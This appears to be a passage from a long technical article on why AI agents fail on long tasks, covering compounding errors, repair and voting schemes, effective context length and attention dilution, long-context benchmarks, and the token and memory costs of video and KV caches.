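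The rest of their data points the other way. On the two-hour tasks, eight of the ten models beat the prediction from the same calculation, including Mistral Nemo. GLM-4.5 Air fell short by less than its margin of error, so only Qwen3 30B clearly did worse than predicted. The average success rate was 50.5%, a little above the 46% found by making a prediction for each model and taking the mean. Using the average rate instead gives 0.763⁴, or 34%, which exaggerates the difference because it treats a mix of strong and weak models as one average model. Success rates drop sharply after the shortest tasks and then level off, with hardly any change on the longest ones.

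Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to errors that cluster. They say an agent that has taken a wrong turn tends to stay on it. But if every step of a task must be right, clustering slows the decline, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs and leaves more runs free of errors.

The bigger difficulty is that human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of that length needed 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Success fell most where the number of actions grew most, which is good evidence for the basic idea behind compounding.

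*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) avoided this problem by setting the number of steps directly. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. In 28 of the 36 model-task combinations, a curve based on a constant error rate per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop.

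The pattern was different in the task most like an agent's work, where the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 87% at eight links to 13% at sixteen, when compounding would have predicted 76%. Drops like that suggest that something besides compounding causes failures beyond a certain length, but each success rate probably comes from only 15 runs, since all of them are multiples of one fifteenth.

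Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. In the other three tasks, the model received one instruction per turn and kept either the full history or only a carried-over record of the current state and the most recent turns. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

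The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the shortened context also held less information. If a harness throws away details the model still needs, the model will do worse even if long inputs are a burden. This would explain why removing old turns helped in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where only a single running total mattered, but hurt in Mittal's. Khanal and colleagues had a comparable result when they gave agents a scratchpad for notes. On the longer tasks, it helped none of the ten models and made six worse, partly because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space.

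Mittal's projections for real work are unreliable. From an average reliability of 0.61 per step, the paper projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. Reaching 42% at eight steps would take a reliability of 0.90 per step, and reaching 24% at a hundred steps would take 0.986, so no single reliability produces both figures. Mittal may have averaged the predictions for many models and tasks, some of them nearly perfect, but then the projections would not follow the simple law the paper describes.

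The models in both studies are also weak by current standards. Mittal's include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Today's coding agents routinely make far more than sixteen tool calls in a job, so we can infer little about current models from the lengths at which these older ones failed.

### What repair does to the sum

So far, every error has counted as fatal. In practice, agents catch many of their own mistakes, as when a test fails and the agent corrects the code. If an agent makes errors at a rate *e* per step and repairs a share *c* of them, the rate that matters for the final result is

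*e*(1 − *c*)

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs none has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the even chance extends to about 690 steps, and if it repairs 99%, to about 6,900. For an even chance of finishing 1,000 steps, it would have to repair 93%.

An agent's horizon can therefore grow a great deal even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Repairing 95% of them instead of 90% doubles the horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's first paper, Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons have grown, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better tool use.

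Better repair could also explain Ord's observation that people's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord notes that the difference could also come from mixing people of different ability, just as a mixture of tasks can make a hazard appear to fall.

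How many errors an agent can repair depends on how many it can detect. A crash shows that a program has a problem, and an agent can usually undo a wrong turn in a maze in a few moves. But if the agent misunderstands what the user wanted, its work may pass every test and still be wrong. Such errors limit the benefit of repair. If 5% of errors escape every available check, even perfect repair of the rest can make the horizon at most 20 times as long.

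Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which asking models to reconsider their answers made some correct answers wrong. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and its checker repairs 90% of them, but also breaks one correct step in 200. The remaining error rate is then about 0.6% instead of 0.1%, and the agent can manage only about 116 steps instead of 690. This matters more as the agent gets more accurate, because nearly every step the checker examines is then a correct one that it could break.

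How often the agent's work is checked also matters. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, the agent's error rate is 0.5% per step, and the checks are perfect, but the agent can fix a mistake only by redoing the work since the last good point. If it checks only at the end, it will succeed in about one attempt in 150, so it will need about 150,000 steps on average. If it checks every 100 steps, it will need about 1,650. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of earlier ones, which is often untrue of METR's tasks.

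### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case of frequent checking, in which every step is checked. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed completely as the number increased.

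The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for each move. The model receives only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats each call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also discards any answer that is unusually long or in the wrong format, because both turned out to be signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

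If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, which is about the rate Meyerson and colleagues observed for answers of normal length. Without voting, it would have essentially no chance of making a million moves correctly. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, a wrong move is accepted about once in a million moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is about 35%. With a lead of three, a wrong move is accepted about once in a billion moves, and the chance rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

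MAKER solved the puzzle without error using a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. A larger model might have made fewer mistakes per move, but would have cost thousands of dollars more to run.

Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test reliability, and a short computer program can also solve it. Several features of the setup made their method work. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each call could start fresh because the position of the disks contains everything that matters about earlier moves. With the strategy fixed, there is only one correct move at each point, so the method can count votes by matching identical answers. The errors were also mostly independent. When GPT-4.1 mini tried the same 10,000 moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times.

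Few jobs have all these features. Two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways, so matching answers are a poor test of whether a fix is right. The best next step may also depend on something the agent read hours ago. In software, tests can replace votes, but only for the parts of the job they cover. Using longer steps doesn't solve the problem, because the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of decisions in each step, as two answers become less likely to match all the way through. Meyerson and colleagues had some early success in getting models to break up large multiplications on their own, but they leave open which important problems can be divided this way.

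Zhao's experiment offers some support for dividing a task where possible. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. In practice, the hard part is making sure that the intermediate value is correct.

### When one step is hard

Voting also fails if the model is usually wrong about a particular step. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%, and requiring a larger lead reduces it further.

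Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave the models the strategy and made a separate call for each move. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning, never solved the version with 15 pieces on each side, which takes 255 moves, even with voting. It solved the version with 16 pieces on each side, which takes 288 moves, in 96% of runs. The longer puzzle was easier because it happened not to contain a move that the model consistently got wrong.

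Longer tasks are more likely to include at least one step like this, so average success falls as tasks get longer, even though length has little to do with each failure. On any particular task, an agent will tend to succeed nearly always or hardly ever. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern in most of METR's repeated runs.

As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé propose giving the model a little more context. When the votes on a move disagree, their system has the model work out the next eight moves as well, starting from both the current position and the one before. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct it. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. The smaller o4-mini, which had never solved the 13-piece version with voting alone, solved it in 76% of runs.

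Completely separating the steps protects each one from earlier mistakes, but it also removes the information needed to detect those mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly had trouble with different moves. They suggest combining several models, so that voting could correct errors that any one model makes consistently.

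## Does a model use everything in its context window?

A model can use a text poorly even when the text fits in its context window. Researchers therefore measure a model's effective context length, the longest input on which it still does a given task well. The best models of late 2026 can find a planted passage almost anywhere in a million tokens, but they make more mistakes when an answer depends on many facts scattered through an input of that size.

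Effective length depends on the task as well as the model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of question. On ordinary questions about a document, the model's accuracy fell from 86.4% with 4,000 tokens of input to 71.4% with 64,000. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no keywords with the sentence that answers it, accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. If the threshold is 70% accuracy, the model's effective length is at least 64,000 tokens on the first task and under 4,000 on the second.

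### Attention spread over more tokens

In attention, each comparison between a query and a key produces a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one relevant token scores *s* and *n* others score zero. The relevant token's share is then

*e*ˢ / (*e*ˢ + *n*)

If a text has a thousand irrelevant tokens, a relevant token with a score of 6.9 gets half of the attention. If the text grows to a million tokens and the score stays the same, that token's share drops to 0.1%. To keep the share at half, the score *s* must equal ln *n*, where *n* is the number of irrelevant tokens. The required score is 13.8 at a million tokens, and it rises by about 0.7 each time the text doubles in length.

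*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution eventually affects every transformer with a finite vocabulary and attention over the whole input, because its scores are bounded. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the logarithmic rule also holds when several tokens are relevant. Neither result shows that a million tokens is too many. A model that could give the relevant token a score of 20 would keep half its attention on that token among 485 million competitors.

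The toy model leaves out a lot. Irrelevant tokens don't all score zero, and their contributions may partly cancel out. If those contributions point in random directions, their sum grows only with the square root of *n*, and the relevant token's contribution matches it once *s* reaches half of ln *n*, or 6.9 at a million tokens. A real model also has many attention heads in each layer, and later layers can build on the output of earlier ones. A reasoning model can copy a passage into its reasoning, close to where it will be used. The formula also assumes that the relevant token already has a high score, though recognising what is relevant is often the hard part.

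Models also waste some attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes "attention sinks", a few tokens at the start of the input that absorb a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that a sink that takes half the attention is more harmful at a million tokens than at four thousand, because each useful token's share is already so small. The paper also separates dilution from the amount of computation required, since a design that reduces computation does not necessarily direct more attention to useful tokens.

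If dilution is a cause of errors, sharpening the scores as the input grows should help. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the main obstacle when a model must pick out the right document from up to a million tokens. One remedy it tests multiplies every score by the logarithm of the collection's size and by an adjustable factor that starts at 0.43. In the toy model, a relevant token with an original score of at least 2.3 would then keep at least half the attention at any length.

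*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that, in one test model given 16,000 tokens of input, a logarithmic correction raised the success rate from 99% to 100% for finding a single planted item and from 92% to 98% for finding the right item among several. On a task that required following a chain of variables, each defined by the one before, the rate rose only from 17% to 19%. Dilution therefore explained most of this model's errors in finding the right item among several, but very few of its errors in following chains.

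### What training leaves out

A model must also learn to relate tokens that are far apart, but its training data contains few examples of long distances. A text of 4,000 tokens has 3,999 pairs of adjacent tokens but only one pair that is 3,999 tokens apart. Even if every training text filled the window, the longest third of the distances would account for only a ninth of all pairs, and most texts are much shorter than the window.

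*Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) tested this explanation on models trained with windows of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, using 500 trials at each input length. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in training, despite the difference in window size. The number of examples at a given distance predicted effective length better than window size did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that distances that seldom occur in training produce only tiny adjustments to the weights. It adds that most open models have an effective length well under half their training length.

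A method called STRING replaces the rarely trained distances with shorter, well-trained ones while the model is reading, without changing its weights. In the Qwen2.5-7B tests, it raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 26.7%. Unfamiliar distances were evidently part of the problem, but most answers were still wrong.

Training on long texts doesn't by itself teach a model to use its whole context window, because the model can usually predict the next word from nearby text. To finish a sentence on page 300 of a novel, it mostly needs the text on that page. Only an occasional sentence depends on a detail from page 12, so the model gets little training in using distant text.

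The evidence for this third explanation is thinner. In the *FocuSFT* experiments, a model given standard fine-tuning directed 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context, and a training method designed to counter dilution raised that to 41.4%. This shows that training can change where attention goes, but establishing that a shortage of long-range examples caused the low figure would require an experiment that varied only the number of such examples.

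### Finding one passage, or one of eight

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning and end of an input more reliably than information in between. They named this weakness, now the best known, "lost in the middle". *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns researchers about the related tendency to favour recent text, which can make a model overlook instructions from much earlier.

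The usual check for both problems is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a tester inserts an out-of-place sentence at various depths in a long document and asks the model about it. This test is now too easy to tell leading models apart. CodingFleet, a company blog, lists scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3 at a million tokens. *SCOUT* (2026) argues that such scores create an illusion that long context is solved. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) had already pointed out that the inserted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find than a plot detail in a real novel.

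RULER, a suite from 2024, was an early attempt at a harder test. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes RULER's 13 tasks, which cover retrieval, tracing a chain of references, combining information from the whole input, and answering questions. Several tests in use today are harder versions of one of these tasks.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) makes retrieval harder by including several similar replies. The model reads a long conversation in which the user has asked several times for nearly the same thing, such as a poem about a particular animal. It must then reproduce one of the replies, such as the third. In the eight-needle version, eight replies fit the description, and the model can distinguish them only by their order.

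The toy model shows why this is difficult. Suppose seven rivals each score one point less than the right passage. Even if the window contains nothing else, the right passage gets only 28% of the attention, and it needs a lead of about 1.9 points to get half.

The table shows scores on the second version of the eight-needle test. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI, those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from CodingFleet, and the rest from besthub.dev's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*.

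| Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score at up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% (128,000 to 256,000 tokens) | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (128,000 to 256,000 tokens) | 78.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000 to 512,000 tokens) | 96.3% |

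OpenAI's best score near a million tokens rose from 36.6% with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to 96.3% with GPT-6 Astra, released later that year. Both models accept about a million tokens, so the improvement came from better use of the window. GPT-6 Astra's score still drops on the longest inputs, but by less than four points, compared with about 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6, the version before it. CodingFleet attributes the drop to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. Whatever the reason, a new version can lose this ability while its advertised window stays the same.

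Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's long-input figures are for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, while the Claude and Gemini figures are for a full million, which is harder. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) scores Opus 4.6 at 76% instead of 78.3%. Mai and Attia found that developers had used different versions of MRCR and the needle test on different models, and that Google had reported scores on an internal version that outsiders couldn't run.

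### When the words don't match

Attention can easily find a word that appears in both the question and the text, because similar tokens tend to produce high scores. The NoLiMa benchmark avoids such shared words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence places a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use its own knowledge to link the opera house to Dresden while searching through irrelevant text.

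Small models still do very badly at this. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. When the researchers adjusted Qwen2.5-7B's position encoding according to the question, its score at 4,000 tokens rose from 36.7% to 56.5%. The adjustment added no new facts, so the model must already have had the knowledge for many of the questions it had been getting wrong. The much larger leading models probably do better, but a high MRCR score doesn't establish that, because an MRCR question describes the target passage in the same words as the original request.

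Chroma's July 2025 report, *Context Rot*, argued more broadly that input length itself hurts performance. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on simple tasks with varying amounts of input. In some tests, it changed how closely the question resembled the passage containing the answer, added misleading passages, or altered the structure of the surrounding text. In another, the model only had to copy a long series of repeated words. Reliability declined as inputs grew, even on the copying task, which required no searching or interpretation.

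Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models shouldn't read everything. Other researchers have since found similar results. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the correct passage in the input and added either random passages or ones that a search engine had ranked as relevant to the question. The relevant-looking passages hurt performance more, and the difference grew with the number of passages added. On another benchmark, models that read a selection of passages did better than models that read the full context, whatever the size of the selection.

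This matters for agents because, as in the bug fix, their contexts fill up with outdated text that resembles the information they need. A benchmark padded with random filler is a much easier test.

Researchers disagree about whether models mainly fail to find the right passage or fail to use it once they have found it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the first view. It extends NoLiMa to inputs of a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer, so lucky guesses don't count. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) takes the second view, as its title indicates. Zhao's chains of sums also support the second view, since a slightly longer prompt made the same steps less reliable. Both views could be right, because a long input can make a fact harder to find and also make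 the work that follows less reliable.

### Reasoning over scattered facts

GraphWalks tests lookup and multi-step reasoning separately. The model reads a very long list of links between points in a network. In the easier task, called Parents, it names every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder task, breadth-first search, it starts at one point and follows the links outward for several steps, then names the points it reaches. Answers are scored by F1, which penalises both missed points and wrong ones.

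Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on Parents, which tests direct links, but only 79.4 on breadth-first search, which requires following longer paths. Its breadth-first search score fell about 12 points, from 91.1, when the input grew from 256,000 tokens to a million. The earlier Opus 4.8 lost almost 18 points over the same increase, falling from 85.9 to 68.1. This weakness is therefore shrinking as well, though more slowly than the one MRCR measures.

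Compounding errors could explain most of the gap between the two tasks, since a model that gets each lookup right 97.5% of the time will get nine in a row right about 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, because F1 is not a probability and the search doesn't always take nine lookups.

*CorpusQA* (2026) tests work closer to an analyst's job, with questions that require facts from across a collection of documents. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2%. With a million tokens, Gemini fell to 50.7%, still far ahead of the other two models tested at that length. MiniMax-M1-80k, an open model, scored 11.6%. These models all date from 2025, and given the MRCR results, current ones would probably do much better. *CorpusQA* also includes collections of four million and ten million tokens, but these were too long for the tested models' context windows, so the researchers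 gave them to systems that search the documents or take notes.

Anthropic has moved away from tests of this kind. The long-context section of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains only one benchmark, ProgramBench. In this test, an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and must rebuild the source code without seeing the original. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Some of Fable 5.1's runs filled the entire million-token window.

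That is good evidence that an agent can do useful work with a very full context, and the task is much more like real programming than searching for poems is. It is weaker evidence of how well the model uses the window. Anthropic doesn't break the score down by context length, and the longest runs are probably those on the hardest programs, so even a breakdown would mix the effects of length and difficulty. An agent can also make up for something it failed to retain by rerunning its program or reopening a file.

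*LOCA-bench* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of length. It keeps an agent's task the same while the description of the agent's surroundings grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five versions at each size. Lower scores on the larger versions can therefore be attributed to the extra material rather than a harder goal.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can also lose track of a conversation that takes up almost none of its window. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions, such as a maths word problem, into fragments. The first turn gave the general aim, and each later turn added one detail. Models did clearly worse this way than when they received the same information all at once.

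The conversations are short, so neither dilution nor unfamiliar distances can explain much of this. A more likely cause is that the model guesses at the missing details, answers too early and relies on that answer from then on. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found. Starting again with all the requirements in one message would often help, but a larger window would not.

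Agents meet this situation whenever a user adds a request halfway through a job. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes mistook such a message for a new goal and forgot the original request or its constraints. It describes GPT-6 Astra as better at adding new requirements without dropping the broader task. Its launch announcement gives no score for this, though it does give figures for how well the model retrieves planted passages.

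## How much video fits in a context window, and what does holding it cost?

A million-token context window holds a few hours of video at most, while the same number of tokens of text lasts an agent much longer. At Gemini's default settings, the window holds just under three hours of footage, or about 55 minutes at the higher resolution needed for reading text on a screen. In a plain transformer with 70 billion parameters, the KV cache that keeps a million tokens available to the model takes up about 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much memory as the model's weights.

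### From frames to tokens

A video is a series of still frames, often 30 per second. Models usually get only some of them, a practice called frame sampling. Gemini takes one frame per second by default, according to Google's guide to video input, so it skips 29 of every 30 frames in a 30-frame-per-second video.

An image encoder, a network placed in front of the language model, cuts each sampled frame into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers in the format the language model uses for words. A frame shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels and cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all. To save space, many models merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, which leaves 256 tokens. Some also merge matching patches from two consecutive frames, which halves the count. Attention then works the same way on image tokens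 as on any others, and each takes up one place in the context window.

Google's *Media resolution* lists a maximum of 70 tokens a frame for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models by default, and 280 at the high setting. Sound adds 25 tokens a second at either setting. At one frame a second, each second of video therefore takes 95 or 305 tokens, plus a few for timestamps. Google's video guide lists 66 or 258 tokens a frame and 32 a second for sound, but the totals differ by only about 5%. Google Cloud's *Video understanding* lists the 66 and 258 figures for models older than Gemini 3.

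### How many hours fit

The table applies the newer Gemini token counts to several frame rates. Two rows leave out sound. One uses Epoch AI's assumption for screen recordings, and the other is for a recording sent as separate screenshots at 2,240 tokens each, the setting Google suggests for agents that operate a computer.

| Frames sampled | Tokens per frame | Tokens per hour | Fits in 1 million tokens | Fits in 10 million tokens |
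|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every two seconds | 70 | 216,000 | 4 h 38 min | 46 h |
| 1 a second (Gemini's default) | 70 | 342,000 | 2 h 55 min | 29 h |
| 1 a second | 280 | 1.1 million | 55 min | 9 h |
| 2 a second (Epoch AI) | 250 | 1.8 million | 33 min | 5.6 h |
| 30 a second | 70 | 7.7 million | 8 min | 1.3 h |
| 2 screenshots a second | 2,240 | 16.1 million | under 4 min | 37 min |
| 30 a second | 280 | 30.3 million | 2 min | 20 min |

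Google says a million-token window holds up to three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high resolution. The one-hour figure is slightly too high, because by Google's count a one-hour lecture at high resolution takes about 1.08 million tokens, and Gemini 4 has 1,048,576 for the video, the question and the answer together.

A developer may also limit the number of images in a request. Anthropic raised its maximum from 100 to 600, according to *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. At one frame a second, 600 images cover ten minutes of video. If each took 250 tokens, they would fill only 15% of the million-token window.

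In July 2026 the startup Refiant launched Protea, a set of models whose flagship has a ten-million-token window, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026). Refiant offers it for whole codebases, regulatory archives and years of clinical-trial data. If such a model took in video at Gemini's default rate, it could hold a little over a day of footage.

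Epoch AI also considers a window of ten billion tokens, which nobody has built. At 500 tokens per second of video, it would hold 20 million seconds, or about 231 days of continuous footage. For someone who spends six hours a day at a screen, that would cover more than 900 working days.

How soon a context window could hold a year of continuous operation depends on the assumed growth rate. In *Why Context Windows Won't Save Us*, samzliu equates a million tokens with roughly an hour of operation, so a year would take a window about 10,000 times as large. If windows grow tenfold every two years, that will take eight years. samzliu is building memory tools for agents and so has a commercial reason to expect a long wait. Epoch AI put growth at 30-fold a year, and at that rate it would take under three years. The leading developers' windows have not grown even at the slower rate and are still about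 the same size as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was.

### What sampling leaves out

Brief events are the easiest to miss. If an event lasts *d* seconds and the system samples *f* frames a second, the chance that at least one frame shows it is *d* × *f*, up to a maximum of 1. An error message shown for a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in Gemini's default sample of one frame a second. Sampling five frames a second would guarantee capturing it, but the frames would take five times as many tokens.

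Tracking motion takes even more frames. A single frame of a tennis rally shows where the ball is but not how fast it is going, and at one frame per second, the ball may be back on the same side of the net by the next frame. To follow a repeated movement, such as a hand waving three times a second, a system has to sample more than twice per cycle, or more than six frames a second. At lower rates, the hand can appear to wave slowly or not at all. Google warns that its default frame rate can miss details in fast action, and Google Cloud recommends a higher rate for such footage and a lower one for nearly static video such as lectures.

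Small print disappears for a different reason, which is that each token covers too much of the frame. A full-HD frame has about two million pixels, so at 70 tokens a frame, each token covers nearly 30,000 pixels, or about 200 characters in an ordinary code editor. At 280 tokens, each covers about 50 characters, and at 2,240, about six, close to the four characters in a typical text token. The comparison is loose because an image token can carry more detail than a text token, but it fits Google's advice that 70 tokens are enough for most descriptions of actions and that the high setting is needed for reading dense text or making out small details.

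This makes Epoch AI's 250 tokens a frame look low for office work, where much of the important information on a screen is text. Epoch AI acknowledges this in a note. But its frame rate is probably too high, because a screen often stays the same for several seconds. An agent that took one screenshot every five seconds at 2,240 tokens each would use 448 tokens a second, almost the same as Epoch AI's 500. Half an hour per million tokens therefore seems about right for screen work, though not for the reasons Epoch AI gives.

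Generating video takes far more tokens than processing it as input. Google bills 5,792 output tokens for each second of 720p video that its Omni Flash model generates, about 80 times the 70 tokens Gemini uses for a sampled frame. The two kinds of token are not equivalent, but a model generating video has to produce every frame in enough detail for a person to view. For video input, a rough representation of each second can be enough, provided that nobody asks about details it omits.

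### A year of work as text

Text takes up far less room than video. Epoch AI estimates that a day of reading and thinking comes to about 100,000 tokens. This figure is rounded up from 30,000 tokens of reading, or about three research papers, and 60,000 tokens for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. Epoch AI's yearly total of about 35 million tokens assumes almost no days off. With 250 working days, the total would be 25 million.

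Six hours of screen recording at 500 tokens a second comes to 10.8 million tokens, about 108 times as much as a day of text. The size of the window an agent needs to remember a year of work depends mostly on whether text is an adequate record. If it is, the window needs to be 35 times today's size, but if the agent has to keep the recordings, it needs to be several thousand times today's size.

A text record may well be enough for a lawyer or a programmer, but most of what a surgeon or a bicycle mechanic knows how to do never gets into words. Epoch AI acknowledges that summaries lose much of how people do a task, though it thinks a much larger window would leave room for richer notes. The estimate also assumes that somebody has recorded the work. Few people write down their thoughts at 125 words a minute, so a real text record would contain documents, messages and transcripts, but little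 of the reasoning that connected them.

### The memory each token takes up

Every token in the window has an entry in the KV cache. In each layer, the model stores one key and one value for each KV head. (A layer runs many attention operations, called heads, side by side, and several of them often share one set of keys and values to save memory.) The size of a token's entry is therefore

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

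The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each contains. Meta's older open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens take up 328 gigabytes, and ten billion take up 3.3 petabytes.

A text token represents about four characters, which take up four bytes in a text file, so its cache entry is about 80,000 times larger than the text. The ratio is smaller for video, but still large. Half an hour of HD film streamed at five megabits a second is a file of about 1.1 gigabytes, while its cache at Epoch AI's rate would take up about 295 gigabytes. The cache is so large because it holds the results of the model's processing at every layer.

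The next table compares this model's cache with the fast memory in Nvidia's AI servers. It assumes that the memory holds nothing else, though the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up another 0.14 terabytes.

| Server | Fast memory | Tokens of cache | Footage at 500 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100 chips | 0.64 TB | 2 million | 1.1 hours |
| 8 B200 chips | 1.44 TB | 4.4 million | 2.4 hours |
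| GB200 NVL72 rack | 14 TB | 43 million | 24 hours |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 20 TB | 61 million | 34 hours |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack (announced) | 147 TB | 449 million | 10 days |

Holding Epoch AI's year of text would take 11.5 terabytes of memory, which already fits in one GB200 rack with room left for the model's weights. The ten-billion-token window would fill 234 of those racks, or 23 of the announced Rubin Ultra racks.

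All that memory would serve a single user. A provider normally spreads the cost of a server by running many conversations on it at once. They share the model's weights, but each needs its own cache. Long contexts are expensive largely because their caches take up memory that other customers' conversations could use. With this model loaded, a server with eight B200 chips has room for nearly 400 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, or three of a million tokens each.

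The leading developers don't publish the dimensions of their models, and many newer designs shrink the cache considerably, so the example is only a guide to scale. Even a cache a tenth of the size would need 23 GB200 racks to hold ten billion tokens.

### Reading the footage once

Before a model can answer a question about a video, it has to process every token and fill the cache. The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the input's length, while the rest of the work grows in proportion to that length.

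The same model shows where the square starts to dominate. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads, and each comparison takes about four operations for every number in a head. Over 80 layers, comparing one token with one earlier token takes 4 × 64 × 128 × 80, or 2.6 million operations. The rest of the model takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. Reading *n* tokens therefore takes roughly

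1.3 million × *n*² + 140 billion × *n*

operations. The two terms are equal at about 107,000 tokens, which at Gemini's default rate is 19 minutes of video. At a million tokens, attention accounts for nine tenths of the work.

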